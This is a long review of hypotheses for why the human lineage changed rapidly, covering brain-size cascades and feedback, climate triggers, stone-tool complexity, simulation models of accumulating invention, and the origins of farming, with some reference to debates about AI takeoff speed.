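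Selection can act fast without leaving a visible trend, even in a fossil record far better than the hominin one. Hunt describes about 5,000 fossil sticklebacks, small fish whose bony armour shrank under selection, preserved in lake sediment with countable yearly layers. Earlier tests had found no directional change, even with a sample every 250 years. A model in which the armour evolved quickly towards a new optimum and then stayed near it fitted much better than drift, although it implied fitness differences of only 5 per cent or less. Hunt notes that at coarser resolution the change would look like a jump between two samples. Hominin skulls are far too few and too poorly dated to reveal such an episode.

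A jump in what brains could do may also not show up in their volume. Tattersall and colleagues date the beginning of symbolic thought, in which people mentally recombine signs that stand for things, to about 100,000 years ago or somewhat earlier. They think it required a reorganised brain rather than a larger one, and that brains shrank afterwards because this way of thinking needed less tissue. Their explanation is speculative, but brain volume did fall while human technology was advancing.

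## Explanations of why the human line changed so much

Chimpanzees and humans have had the same length of time to evolve since their lineages split, so an explanation of the human line must also fit the fact that the chimpanzee line changed much less. It must also specify whether it concerns brain size, individual reasoning ability or a society's technology, since each can grow without the others. Most research concerns brain size, although the contrast with chimpanzees is most striking in technology.

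### A cascade under steady selection

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) expanded his idea of a cascade as part of an argument that an artificial intelligence could rapidly improve itself. He assumed that the character of natural selection had been "essentially constant" throughout the evolution of mammals, since nothing as fundamental as sexual reproduction appeared in that time. Even if he is right about how selection worked, search effort could have risen because selection could have come to favour better brains more strongly.

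As in 2008, his main evidence is that improvement does not seem to have become harder. If each gain in intelligence had needed ten times as much selection as the one before, *Homo erectus* should have taken about ten times as long to become *Homo sapiens* as australopiths took to become *H. erectus*, but it did not. Other species should also have had time to catch up, with chimpanzees reaching some simpler form of language while humans slowly evolved full grammar. But comparing humans with living apes exaggerates the lead humans had for most of prehistory, because Neanderthals, whose brains were as large as ours, survived until about 40,000 years ago.

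The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation reorganises the brain so that it can do the same thinking on 19 per cent. If extra thinking no longer brought much benefit, selection should shrink the brain and divert the saved energy elsewhere, for instance to the immune system. But brains grew, so Yudkowsky concluded that better organisation had made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists call the equivalent effect the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, people may spend more on lighting in total because each unit of light is cheaper. Larger brains would in turn have made further reorganisation more valuable.

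This cascade, in which one kind of improvement makes another more valuable, is plausible. But a richer diet could also have enlarged the brain just by supplying more energy for brain tissue, without any change in how the brain was organised.

A cascade of genetic changes also takes time, because a mutation that helps only in combination with another can't spread until the other is common. A mutation that raises the number of offspring by a fraction *s* has roughly this chance of spreading through a population of *N* individuals, and takes roughly this long to do so:

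chance of spreading = 2*s*

generations needed = 2 ln(*N*) / *s*

A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 500,000 has a 6 per cent chance of spreading to everyone. If it does, the spread takes about 875 generations, or 22,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. In two million years, about 90 such mutations could spread strictly one after another, even if each appeared as soon as the previous one had finished spreading. Yudkowsky used this limit to explain why human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains rather than new organs, however strong selection may have been.

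The same formulas suggest that the benefits of each mutation can't have dwindled to almost nothing. A mutation with an advantage of 0.03 per cent would have taken more than two million years to spread, and 99.9 per cent of such mutations would have died out. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this argument might not hold if people preferred mates who were even slightly cleverer, because a tiny gain in ability could then have led to many more offspring.

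He also conceded that the record does not establish a cascade under steady selection, because stronger selection, which he had already come to accept, could by itself explain the accelerating progress. He expected selection to strengthen because the more hominins did with their brains, the more their success depended on having a good one. A cascade under steady selection would therefore be less likely if genetic evidence showed that selection on brains intensified whenever their growth sped up, or if evidence showed that the important mutations could have spread in any order.

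The human line might instead have passed through one extraordinarily unlikely step. Our existence can't show how unlikely it was, because on planets where intelligence never evolved there is nobody to notice. Yudkowsky uses an argument from Hanson about lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which normally takes longer than five hours. The few who succeed will, on average, have opened the locks at roughly even intervals, even if one lock is ten times harder than another. Evolutionary steps that would normally take longer than the time available should therefore be spread across the whole history of life, and the few million years between australopiths and modern humans are too short to be a plausible gap between two of them. The argument still allows a first step that would normally take about a million years, and a cascade doesn't require a rarer one.

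### Problems that grow because of the response to them

Ben-Dor and Barkai start from a problem with most explanations of human brain size. If a larger brain helps with a task of fixed difficulty, such as finding food in open grassland, further increases eventually use more energy than they bring in, and selection holds the brain at the best compromise. Suppose every extra 100 millilitres of brain uses two units of energy, and that successive increases bring in four, three, two and one. The brain will grow by about 300 millilitres, then stop unless brain tissue comes to need less energy or the task becomes harder in a way that makes extra tissue more useful.

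A long period of growth therefore requires either a series of separate problems that all happened to favour larger brains, or one problem that kept growing. Ben-Dor and Barkai call the second kind a gradient. A gradient involves feedback when the lineage's own response makes the problem harder for later generations. Several well-known hypotheses have this form.

| Hypothesis | What larger brains help with | Why the problem grows | What would count against it |
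|---|---|---|---|
| Social brain | Keeping track of relationships in a group | Cleverer animals can live in larger groups | Brains grew while group size, measured independently, did not |
| Cultural brain | Learning and remembering what others know | Good learners add to what there is to learn | Brains grew while populations were small, scattered and losing knowledge |
| Prey-size decline | Catching smaller, faster animals | Hunters remove the largest prey first | Weapons and tools changed before prey became smaller |

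The need for protection from predators may have started the process described by the social brain hypothesis. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, Dunbar (2026) compared 31 pairs of related primate species. Primates can protect themselves from predators by growing larger bodies or by living in larger groups, and he found that increases in brain size were associated with larger groups. Brains grew substantially only in species that ate more fruit. He thinks the fruit provided the energy for the extra brain tissue but did not cause the growth. He argues that hominins followed a similar path, starting with the australopiths.

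Dunbar treats life on the ground as riskier because there are fewer trees to escape into. Hominins that moved into open country would then have needed large groups more than apes that stayed near trees. This may partly explain why chimpanzees did not follow.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, warn that correlations of this kind can't establish causation. Brains may have grown for another reason and then made larger groups possible. The hypothesis is even harder to test on fossils because, as Ben-Dor and Barkai point out, researchers often estimate an extinct species' group size from its brain proportions. Those estimates can't serve as independent evidence that larger groups caused brain growth.

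According to the cultural brain hypothesis, as shared knowledge grows, individuals who can learn more of it benefit, and they add to it in turn. Hominins were already making stone tools 3.3 million years ago, when their brains were still the size of an ape's, which supports the hypothesis. Ben-Dor and Barkai object that knowledge can also be lost. It accumulates reliably only in large, well-connected populations, and the hypothesis does not explain why hominins should have met that condition for two million years. The objection is serious but does not refute the hypothesis, because useful knowledge can increase the population by providing more food, and a larger population might then keep more knowledge.

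Ben-Dor and Barkai propose that hominins hunted the largest animals first. Large animals breed slowly, so their numbers fell faster than they could recover, and each generation of hunters had to rely more on smaller and quicker prey. Hunting this prey rewarded better weapons, planning and cooperation, which depleted the prey further. The loop runs mainly in one direction, and researchers can measure it from animal bones without using brain size. Other carnivores living alongside hominins did not concentrate on the largest prey, so the hypothesis predicts no comparable trend in their brains.

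Ben-Dor and Barkai's hypothesis does better than any of its rivals by their criteria, but they wrote those criteria themselves and assumed each hypothesis's premises were true when comparing them. Other researchers may well dispute their own premises, that hominins were specialised hunters of large animals and did much to reduce prey size. The distinction between fixed and growing problems is more secure than their ranking of the hypotheses.

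In all three hypotheses, one generation's success can strengthen selection on the next, so they explain the change by feedback rather than by a cascade under steady selection.

### Climate as an outside trigger

An older explanation is that the human line began when African grassland spread and forced some apes to adapt to open country. This could explain why hominins and chimpanzees first diverged. But adapting to open country was a problem of fixed size, so it does not explain why brains were still growing millions of years later. Elisabeth Vrba's turnover pulse hypothesis adds climate shifts as further triggers for bursts of extinction and new species, but it explains little about the long intervals between those shifts.

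Richard Potts's variability selection hypothesis is better suited to explaining a long trend. He argued that swings in climate became larger over time, so selection increasingly favoured animals that could cope with many conditions rather than one. He and Tyler Faith identified eight periods of high climate variability in the past five million years. The evidence for the climate itself is good because it comes from oxygen isotopes and windblown dust, which do not depend on hominin activity.

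Ben-Dor and Barkai raise three objections. First, larger climate swings in both directions do not obviously favour change in one direction, and brains did not grow and shrink as variable and stable periods alternated. Second, the hypothesis does not explain where the energy for a larger brain came from. Third, every mammal lineage in Africa lived through the same climate, yet only hominins changed in this way.

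Potts answers the last objection by saying that hominins already walked upright and ate a varied diet, so they could respond in ways that other animals could not. Ben-Dor and Barkai reply that those traits would then explain most of the change. That is partly right, but a trigger usually works only on something that is ready to respond, and the same climate can affect different species differently. The objection about direction is stronger, because climate could have set off particular episodes of change without causing the whole trend.

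Even a single episode can be hard to assign to a cause. At Olorgesailie in Kenya, the climate became much more variable between 400,000 and 320,000 years ago. Over the same period, about 85 per cent of the mammal community changed and a new stone technology replaced the old one. Both Potts's climate hypothesis and the prey hypothesis predict this combination. A site where prey became smaller in a stable climate, or where the climate became variable but prey stayed the same size, would help to distinguish the two. The climate hypothesis would also be weaker if better dating showed that major changes in hominins regularly came before the climate shifts.

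### Brain growth as a by-product

In all these explanations, selection favoured larger brains because of what they could do. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, González-Forero (2024) built a mathematical model in which human-sized brains evolve without any direct selection for brain size.

Each simulated female has a limited supply of energy. Her genes determine how much of it goes at each age to her brain, the rest of her body, and her ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. Brain tissue lets her learn skills that bring in more energy. Selection acts directly only on follicles, because her chance of surviving from one age to the next is fixed and the number of her offspring depends directly only on her mature follicles.

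Brain size can still evolve, because the same mutations may affect both brain and follicles. In simplified form, with the sum running over all ages,

change in brain size ∝ Σ (covariance of brain size with follicles × selection on follicles)

The covariance measures how much the genetic changes that enlarge the brain also increase the number of follicles at a given age. If it is zero at every age, brain size does not evolve, however strong the selection on follicles. In the model, it is negative early in life and positive later. A plausible explanation is that a female who invests in her brain has less energy for reproduction while young, but her skills bring in more energy once she is an adult.

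González-Forero got from australopiths to modern humans by making the simulated females solve more of their food problems alone and letting them benefit from learning for longer, as they might if they could draw on accumulated culture. The adult brain then evolved from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms. Earlier work with the model had found that cooperation led to smaller brains, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills. Competition set off arms races in brain size, but large brains used too much energy for these to end in stable, human-sized brains. Within the model, these results count against social explanations of human brain size.

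The result is less radical than the term "by-product" suggests. At the start of the expansion, a larger brain increased a female's lifetime reproduction by helping her obtain energy. González-Forero counts this as indirect selection. The absence of direct selection also follows from his decision to fix the chance of survival. If cleverer females had been better at escaping predators, selection would have acted on their brains directly.

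The evolutionary starting point also matters. When González-Forero modelled a small-bodied ancestor under the same conditions, its descendants lost almost all their brain tissue. This would not happen in real apes, but the result suggests how two related lineages could respond very differently to similar conditions, as the human and chimpanzee lines may have done.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared the model with the fossil record. It reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of six species of *Homo*, but this is a weak test, because they had chosen the mix of food problems for each species to fit those sizes. The simulated evolutionary paths to those sizes match the fossils less well. Simulated *H. heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals reach their full brain size roughly a million years too early, although the conversion from model time to years is a rough guess. The brain of simulated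 *H. habilis* swings between 400 grams and almost a kilogram before it settles.

Evidence that mutations enlarging the human brain had no effect on fertility would count against the by-product explanation. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite studies that found many genes active in both the brain and the reproductive organs. This overlap is only suggestive, because a gene can be active in two organs without making both larger. They present the explanation as uncertain, and González-Forero wrote that he had shown why human brain size could have evolved, not why it did.

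The model is also relevant to steady optimisation because selection always favoured more follicles, while the new conditions changed how much brain growth this yielded. But González-Forero changed the conditions by hand, so the model can't show whether climate, culture or something else changed them in reality.

### Ability, culture and what selection favoured

Yudkowsky thought that most of the difference between human and chimpanzee minds lay in how the brain is organised rather than in its size. He argued that if enlarging an australopith's brain had been enough, humans would probably have evolved much sooner, because strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly.

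He also warned against crediting individual brains with everything humanity has done. The more of the Moon landing that large populations and writing explain, the less is left for better brains to explain. However, these causes are hard to separate, because chimpanzees would probably never learn algebra even if they could transfer skills directly between minds.

In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher studying how abruptly artificial intelligence might improve, argued that evolution had not been selecting for technological skill. Natural selection favours whatever helps individuals to reproduce now, not skills that will only be useful many generations later. Passing on knowledge can greatly benefit a group while bringing little benefit to the teacher. Chimpanzees might therefore be bad at technology largely because selection never favoured the abilities it requires. Once selection in the human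 line began to favour those abilities, large and easy improvements were available, and technology advanced quickly.

On this view, the jump partly depends on what is measured. One reader compared the jump to that of a physicist who studies physics for years and then quickly masters a branch of algebra. A graph of the physicist's skill at algebra would show a sudden leap that a graph of their skill at physics would not. Total selection on hominins may have been no stronger than before, but selection for cultural skill would have risen from almost nothing, so optimisation of that ability was not steady.

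Richard Ngo, who also works on artificial intelligence, asked in reply why other apes lack a culture like ours. Culture may have been something that would have helped them but that evolution failed to produce, as Christiano's argument requires. Or it may not have been useful until an animal had other abilities, such as a good memory or the social skills to live in large groups. In that case the jump would reflect a real threshold, past which culture became useful. Ngo gave the example of copying a skill. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying it correctly, the skill lasts for an average of ten attempts. At 95 per cent it lasts for 20, so a small improvement in copying doubles how long the skill survives.

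Ngo also considered a third possibility, that cultural skills require complicated adaptations which build on other mental abilities. His very rough estimates were 45 per cent for an oversight, 40 per cent for culture not having been advantageous, and 15 per cent for complexity.

The ideal test would be to breed apes for cultural ability alone. If moderate selection over 100,000 years, far less than the time since the human and chimpanzee lines split, gave them a simple culture, that would support Christiano's view. If they made little progress until their memory or social skills had also improved, that would count against it. A more practical test would be whether wild chimpanzees that learn more from others also leave more surviving offspring. If they do, selection has been favouring cultural learning in chimpanzees too, so a lack of such selection can't explain why they changed less than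 humans did.

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, an essay against using human evolution to forecast artificial intelligence, Quintin Pope argues that individual brains improved smoothly and that the decisive change was in how knowledge was passed on. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of what they learn is lost when they die. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the genes once. Even if only one ten-thousandth of this learning reached the next generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

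The figures are guesses, and one adjustment in a brain is hardly equal to one generation of selection. But the argument explains how technology could leap ahead without a comparable leap in brains. It also means that optimisation was not steady, because a much faster search started alongside natural selection.

One critic replied that animals were passing on what they had learned long before humans existed. Young animals imitate their parents, and some monkey brain cells respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action. If learning from others was already possible and so valuable, it is odd that no other species came to use it much more. Something else, such as fire, symbolic language or cooperation in larger groups, may have made it more valuable. Modern children are unusually good at absorbing knowledge, but this ability may have evolved in response to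 culture, since people have been adapting to culture for thousands of generations. The critic concluded that nobody understands the shift well enough to draw firm lessons from it for or against sudden change.

That seems right about the origin of human culture, although culture can clearly change faster than genes once it accumulates. Pope's explanation would be hard to defend if hominins could pass on large amounts of knowledge a very long time before their technology began to advance faster.

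## Stone tools and models of accumulating invention

Stone tools are the best evidence for when hominins began to pass on large amounts of knowledge, because no other technology survives from every period. The oldest are 3.3 million years old. Archaeologists divide the record into three periods, each much shorter than the one before: the Lower Palaeolithic, which lasted until about 300,000 years ago; the Middle, until about 45,000 years ago; and the Upper, from about 50,000 to 10,000 years ago.

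Two toolmaking traditions of the Lower Palaeolithic each lasted around a million years or more. Oldowan toolmakers struck simple flakes from a stone core, and Acheulean toolmakers also made large hand axes flaked on both faces. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* describes a very long pause after each early innovation, with additive change clearly visible only from about 100,000 years ago.

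Some of this stillness may come from the labels archaeologists use. Paige (2022), in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, points out that they have no consistent rule for how much variation one tradition may contain, so a single name can hide a lot of change. Similar shapes can also mislead. In experiments, people who struck flakes from a core with no design in mind still produced some tools flaked on both faces. Toolmakers a million years apart could therefore have made similar objects without any continuous tradition between them.

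Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the dates of African Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that hominins had ever completely lost the craft of making stone tools. This is consistent with an unbroken tradition, but also with hominins losing the craft and soon reinventing it.

### A revolution 50,000 years ago?

The best-known burst came between about 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, when ornaments and new kinds of tools became more common. At Enkapune Ya Muto, a cave in Kenya, someone made beads from ostrich eggshell about 40,000 years ago. According to Stanford Magazine's *Suddenly Smarter* (2002), the maker thinned each piece and drilled a hole through it, and many broke before they were finished.

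The Stanford anthropologist Richard Klein attributed the burst to a genetic mutation that changed how the brain was organised. If he is right, invention accelerated because the mutation made each person more inventive and so raised search effort, not because of the process of invention itself. Klein (1995) acknowledged that this is hard to test, because skulls show a brain's size but very little of its structure. He also listed evidence against his view, including signs that some Neanderthals behaved in fully modern ways and that some Africans did so more than 90,000 years ago.

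McBrearty and Brooks (2000) argued in *The revolution that wasn't* that the supposed novelties had appeared in Africa much earlier, at scattered places and times, and had accumulated gradually rather than in a sudden change. According to *Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort*, their account has this process starting 200,000 to 150,000 years ago. The same article describes a third position, held by the archaeologist Nicholas Conard, that modern behaviour had several separate origins, some of them outside Africa.

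Dates from individual sites support a staggered sequence. In South Africa, signs of symbolism and complex tools appear about 160,000 years ago and become widespread from about 100,000, according to *Lithic technological responses to Late Pleistocene glacial cycling at Pinnacle Point*. People at Blombos Cave were engraving geometric patterns by about 80,000 years ago. *78,000-year-old record of Middle and Later Stone Age innovation* finds no revolution at Panga ya Saidi in Kenya, where the toolkit changed about 67,000 years ago and other novelties followed piecemeal. At Kisese II in Tanzania, eggshell beads and small blunted blades appear 46,000 to 42,000 years ago, but *Middle and Later Stone Age chronology of Kisese II rockshelter* dates the start of the wider change in stone-working to between 39,000 and 34,300 years ago.

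This is hard to reconcile with a single mutation, which should have produced the new behaviours more or less together. It doesn't rule out that such objects really became more common about 50,000 years ago, because a few early beads show that people could make them, but not that most groups did.

The record does not support smooth accumulation either. In *The revolution that still isn't*, Scerri and Will (2023) reviewed the African evidence region by region and found that innovations started at different times, lasted for different periods, and often led to nothing further. Long stretches show no accumulation. Scerri and Will think people had similar mental abilities throughout, and that population size and contact between populations strongly influenced which abilities show up in the record.

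Dating also affects how sudden the smaller bursts look. Two South African toolmaking traditions, the Still Bay and the Howiesons Poort, became famous as innovative phases that each lasted under 10,000 years. *Neandertal Demise* reports newer dates from the Diepkloof rock shelter that would make both much longer, about as long as Neanderthal traditions of the same age. Researchers still disagree about which dates are right.

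The timing also depends on the measure. Kadowaki, Wakano and colleagues (2024), in *Delayed increase in stone tool cutting-edge productivity at the Middle-Upper Paleolithic transition*, measured more than 5,000 stone tools from five rock shelters in southern Jordan. Toolmakers began producing more long blades at the conventional start of the Upper Palaeolithic, but they got no more cutting edge from each gram of stone than before, and possibly less. The large gain came later, when they switched to much smaller blades. Kadowaki's group warn against treating cutting edge per gram as a simple measure of progress, because a big blade uses more stone for its cutting edge but can be resharpened many times.

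### Counting the steps

Stone tools from every period can be compared by the number of steps needed to make them. Jonathan Paige and the archaeologist Charles Perreault divided 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites into distinct actions and counted them. Making a sharpened flake found in Ethiopia, 2.6 million years old, took three actions.

They compared these counts with what individuals can achieve without cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what it learned from the last. They set this baseline using tools made by other primates, attempts by people with no experience of stone-working, and random flaking. Some chimpanzees in central Africa, for example, make a brush-tipped stick for catching termites in up to six steps, which include splitting and trimming the stick and fraying its end.

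| Period (years ago) | Steps in a toolmaking sequence | Compared with the baseline of 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million | 2 to 4 | Within it |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | 4 to 7 | Overlaps it and slightly exceeds it |
| Since 600,000 | 5 to 18 | Mostly far above it |

The counts for the first period come from ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million*, and the other counts and the baseline come from ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, conclude that hominins probably relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago. That is long before the supposed revolution and close to when larger-brained hominins appear.

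The longest sequence grew by three steps in the 1.2 million years of the middle period and by 11 in the 600,000 years since, about seven times as fast. But the shortest grew by only one step, as toolmakers kept using simple methods while adding much longer ones.

This makes the apparent acceleration sensitive to sampling, since the longest of 50 sequences will usually be longer than the longest of five even if nothing has changed. In a 2022 thesis that drew on more than 1,000 collections of tools, Paige warned that uncertain ages and the larger number of sites from the last million years could affect the date of any acceleration. Paige also put the start of cumulative culture much earlier, at about two million years ago. The thesis used other primates and random flaking as baselines, so the later addition of inexperienced people as a baseline may partly explain the difference.

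The baseline is also a threshold, so even if hominins had slowly been adding steps to their methods for a million years, the comparison would detect cumulative culture only once those methods became too long for an individual to invent.

Ngo's point about accurate copying matters most for long sequences, because a learner can go wrong at every step. If a learner copies each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, a four-step method is copied without error in 81 per cent of attempts, but an 18-step method in only 40 per cent. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, the figure for the 18-step method rises to 83 per cent. A smooth improvement in teaching could therefore produce a fairly abrupt change in tools.

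Other measures give different dates for the main advance. *Identifying Major Transitions in the Evolution of Lithic Cutting Edge Production Rates* reports stone-working experiments in which Oldowan methods produced about 16 millimetres of cutting edge per gram of stone, Middle Palaeolithic methods 21, and later methods 24. Only the gains over the Oldowan were statistically significant, though the latest group contained just six trials. Ben-Dor and Barkai note that tools also shrank over time, fastest while the other two measures were levelling off. Nobody has yet formally tested whether stasis, a random walk or directional change best fits any of these series, as researchers have done for brain size.

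### Rare inventions and the tools that follow them

The biologists Oren Kolodny, Nicole Creanza and Marcus Feldman asked whether invention could produce bursts without a mutation or a change of climate. Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015), in *Evolution in leaps*, simulated a population of fixed size in which four things can happen at each time step:

1. Someone makes a "lucky leap", a major invention such as the fishing net. Each person has the same small chance of doing this, whatever tools already exist.
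2. Someone invents a related tool that the leap has made useful, such as a weight to sink the net, or applies the same idea elsewhere, such as a net for catching land animals. Each leap allows a limited number of these.
3. Someone combines a leap with an existing tool. Only some combinations are useful, and the population forgets the rest.
4. The population loses a tool by chance. This is less likely when more people know it. If the lost tool is a leap, everything that depends on it disappears too.

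Leaps alone would add tools one at a time, but related tools turn each leap into a burst of inventions. *Game-Changing Innovations* (Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman, 2016) gives an example with 20 people, each with a 0.0008 chance of a leap per time step, so a leap occurs about once in 62 steps. Each leap makes 11 related tools possible on average, and the population can invent them almost immediately. A long wait is therefore typically followed by about a dozen new tools at once. The total climbs to about 480 tools and then fluctuates around that level as losses offset inventions.

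In this run the population never grows and its members never become more inventive or less forgetful, so the small bursts are consistent with steady effort. As in the worked example of a cascade, they happen because a hard step is followed by much easier ones that depend on it. When Kolodny's group made related tools and combinations slower to invent, inventions filled the quiet stretches and the curve became smoother.

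These cascades are short because, in the basic model, one leap does not make the next more likely. Combinations make later bursts larger, since each new leap can be combined with more existing tools. In one variant, a combination could itself be a leap, which is closer to the long chains Yudkowsky described. Growth then became very fast, but in some runs it also changed from stepwise to smooth as tools accumulated, presumably because leaps came too often to leave pauses between them. A strong cascade can therefore remove the jumps that a weaker one produces.

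The model also produces sudden losses. If a population forgets how to make nets, it also loses the tools that go with them and must wait for another leap. Losing only the net weights is less serious, because people who still have nets will soon reinvent them. A change of environment can also make many tools useless at once. The damage is worst when such changes are rare, because the population has had time to accumulate specialised tools.

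### Inventions that change the rates

Bursts of a dozen tools seem too small to explain the largest transitions in the record, so in their 2016 paper Kolodny's group let a few leaps change the conditions for further invention. A better way of getting food increased the population by 20 to 60 percent. In separate runs, a better way of preserving knowledge, such as writing, reduced the rate of loss by 10 to 50 percent.

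A larger population invents more and forgets less. If the model includes only leaps and related tools, the number of tools a population can maintain grows with the square of its size, so population growth of 20 to 60 per cent raises that number by 44 to 156 per cent. A population with 480 tools would gain at least 200, compared with about a dozen after an ordinary leap.

These larger bursts come from feedback, because the inventions behind them increase the search effort. Some enlarge the population, so it tries more variants, and others help it retain more of the good ones. The model therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that change from within can look like a jump, but its largest jumps depend on optimisation that is not steady.

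Even so, the bursts do not necessarily come faster as the population grows. Kolodny's group assumed that a large population already uses most of the available food, so each new leap is less likely to increase the supply. This exactly offsets the larger number of leaps, so inventions that raise the population arrive at a constant average rate. In two runs with identical settings, these inventions happened to be widely spaced in one, producing long plateaus and sharp rises, and close together in the other, producing fairly continuous growth. A single history with a few steps is therefore weak evidence about the rules that produced it.

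Kolodny and his colleagues conclude that a burst of new tools may not be evidence of a biological change, which is a fair reason to be cautious about Klein's argument. But their work shows only that culture could have caused such a burst, and they expect that culture, environment and genes all contributed to the real transitions.

### Contact between groups

A population can also gain ideas from its neighbours. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) extended the model to several populations that invent separately and occasionally exchange people. A newcomer brings their old group's major inventions to the new group, whose members can then combine them with their own.

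In their simulations, a single population of 50 people maintained about 40,000 tools, while 50 people split into two isolated groups maintained about 8,000. When the groups exchanged people very rarely, each arrival set off a burst of new tools, and then the number slowly fell back. When exchange was four times as likely, the next newcomer arrived before the number had fallen all the way back, so it stayed higher. These runs assumed that every combination of major inventions was useful, which exaggerates the size of the bursts.

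Each newcomer replaced someone who had died, so the burst did not depend on extra people. The same number of people had more ideas to combine, which is a rise in yield. The newcomer's arrival was also an outside trigger for the receiving group. Contact led to feedback only when Creanza's team allowed some combinations to increase the food supply. A few of the many combinations produced by contact then raised the population, and with frequent exchange the number of tools grew rapidly without levelling off.

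Archaeologists have found some evidence that contact widened at about the time of the cultural change. People moved stone more than 100 kilometres only sporadically in the Middle Palaeolithic but regularly in the Upper Palaeolithic. Researchers usually treat this increase as a result of the cultural change, but Creanza's group suggest it may have been a cause. The distances alone are not proof of wider contact, because people may have carried the stone themselves on long journeys without meeting anyone who had new ideas.

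### Copying what is popular

Bursts can occur even without major inventions, if people prefer to copy whatever is already common. Vidiella, Carrignon and colleagues (2022), in *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change*, simulated people choosing among many versions of a tool, with

chance of choosing a version ∝ *p*^*J* × e^(*βU*)

Here *p* is the share of people already using the version and *U* is how useful it is. *J* measures how strongly people follow the crowd, and *β* measures how well they can judge usefulness. At each step, a small, fixed share of people randomly modify their version.

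When *J* is 1, people copy each version in proportion to its popularity, and higher values put rare versions at a disadvantage. In a group of 1,000 with *J* at 1.5, a version with one user has about 1/32 of the weight it would have under proportional copying. Small improvements therefore die out, and the group keeps its established version until a much better one appears and spreads. Usefulness rose smoothly when *J* was zero and in jumps when *J* was above 1. It rose fastest with *J* at about 1.1 and did not rise at all when conformity was extreme.

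Each run keeps the number of people, the rate of modification and the copying rule fixed, so these jumps are compatible with steady effort. One improvement does not make the next easier, however, so the jumps are not a cascade. Each is more like a population of organisms crossing a fitness valley between two peaks after a wait, except that here copying creates the valley.

### Does a larger population have more tools?

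Kolodny's and Creanza's models both assume that larger populations invent more and lose less. The 2016 paper cites field studies, experiments and theoretical work that support a link between population size and the number or complexity of tools, but also studies that dispute it. Vidiella's group give one reason to expect exceptions. Where people copy the majority, a new idea starts with a smaller share of the people in a larger population, so it needs a bigger advantage to spread.

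*Complexity and technological evolution* argues that some recent experiments test whether larger groups are better at keeping a complex technology, and do not show complexity increasing. It also finds no dataset adequate for testing whether technology in general becomes more complex.

Researchers also disagree about what to count. A list of tools measures their variety but not, for example, how many steps it takes to make them. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* proposes measuring how strongly the parts of a technique depend on one another. By that measure, striking a flake in the late Acheulean involved six nested levels of action, up from four in the Oldowan, mainly because the toolmaker first had to prepare the surface to be struck. Population size could affect one of these measures without affecting the others.

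Population size may be the wrong figure to compare. Kolodny and colleagues simulated a population of 100 in which ten people knew every tool and the rest knew half of them. This population maintained about as many tools as one of fewer than 75 people who all knew every tool. A group whose healers keep their knowledge to themselves may therefore have fewer tools than expected for its size.

Even a strong correlation between population size and invention would not show which caused the other. A population may have grown for some other reason and then invented more, or it may have invented more and then grown because better tools can feed more people.

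### What could tell the explanations apart

The most useful evidence would be the order of events. If inventions that raised the food supply caused a large burst, a new way of getting food should come first, then population growth, then a wide range of new tools. Population estimates would have to come from evidence other than the tools, such as the number and size of sites or the genes of living people. If the population stayed level, feedback through population could not explain the burst, although better preservation of knowledge still could.

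The contents of a burst can also help identify its cause. A cascade from one major invention should consist mostly of tools that are used with it or work in the same way. A change in population or forgetting should eventually enlarge every part of the toolkit. After contact between regions, the new tools should combine features previously found in separate regions, and the burst should fade if contact stops. A mutation should have effects wherever its carriers went, and those effects should not disappear for thousands of years and then return.

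Losses provide a separate test. Kolodny and his colleagues predict that if environmental changes cause most losses, both large and small populations should suffer large losses. They expect losses by chance to be much more common in small populations.

The most distinctive prediction comes from the copying model. Across 108 simulated jumps, the variety of versions in use rose sharply just before each jump and fell soon afterwards, as people tried alternatives and then settled on a new favourite. Archaeologists could look for the same spike in a well-dated sequence of tools, but they would need many samples close together in time. A layer that mixes several centuries of remains would contain both old and new versions, so any change of fashion would look like a brief rise in variety.

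## The move to farming and what followed from it

Farming began several times in places that had little or no contact. Matranga (2024), in *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, counts at least seven populations that invented it between about 12,000 and 5,000 years ago, after some 200,000 years in which everyone lived by hunting and gathering. In Yudkowsky's chain, farming then led to trade, debts and writing. Comparing the regions can show how sudden the move to farming was and whether the later steps followed from it.

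### How long it took to become a farmer

The word "farming" covers several changes that often happened thousands of years apart. Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2014), in *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication*, define cultivation as human activities such as preparing soil and managing the plants that grow in it, and domestication as the changes that make plants differ from their wild relatives. Agriculture begins only when cultivation has become a population's main economic activity.

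*The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property* (Bowles and Choi, 2019) compiles dates for the first domesticated crops and the first state or near-state in each of eight regions. Cultivation probably began centuries before the first domesticated crops.

| Region | First domesticated crops (years ago) | First state (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest Asia | 11,500 (wheat, barley) | 5,500 |
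| Northern Peru | 10,000 (arrowroot) | 2,200 |
| Mexico | 9,000 (squash) | 2,400 |
| China | 8,000 (millet, rice) | 4,100 |
| Highland New Guinea | Over 7,000 (yam, banana, taro) | None before colonisation |
| West Africa | 5,000 (sorghum) | 1,500 |
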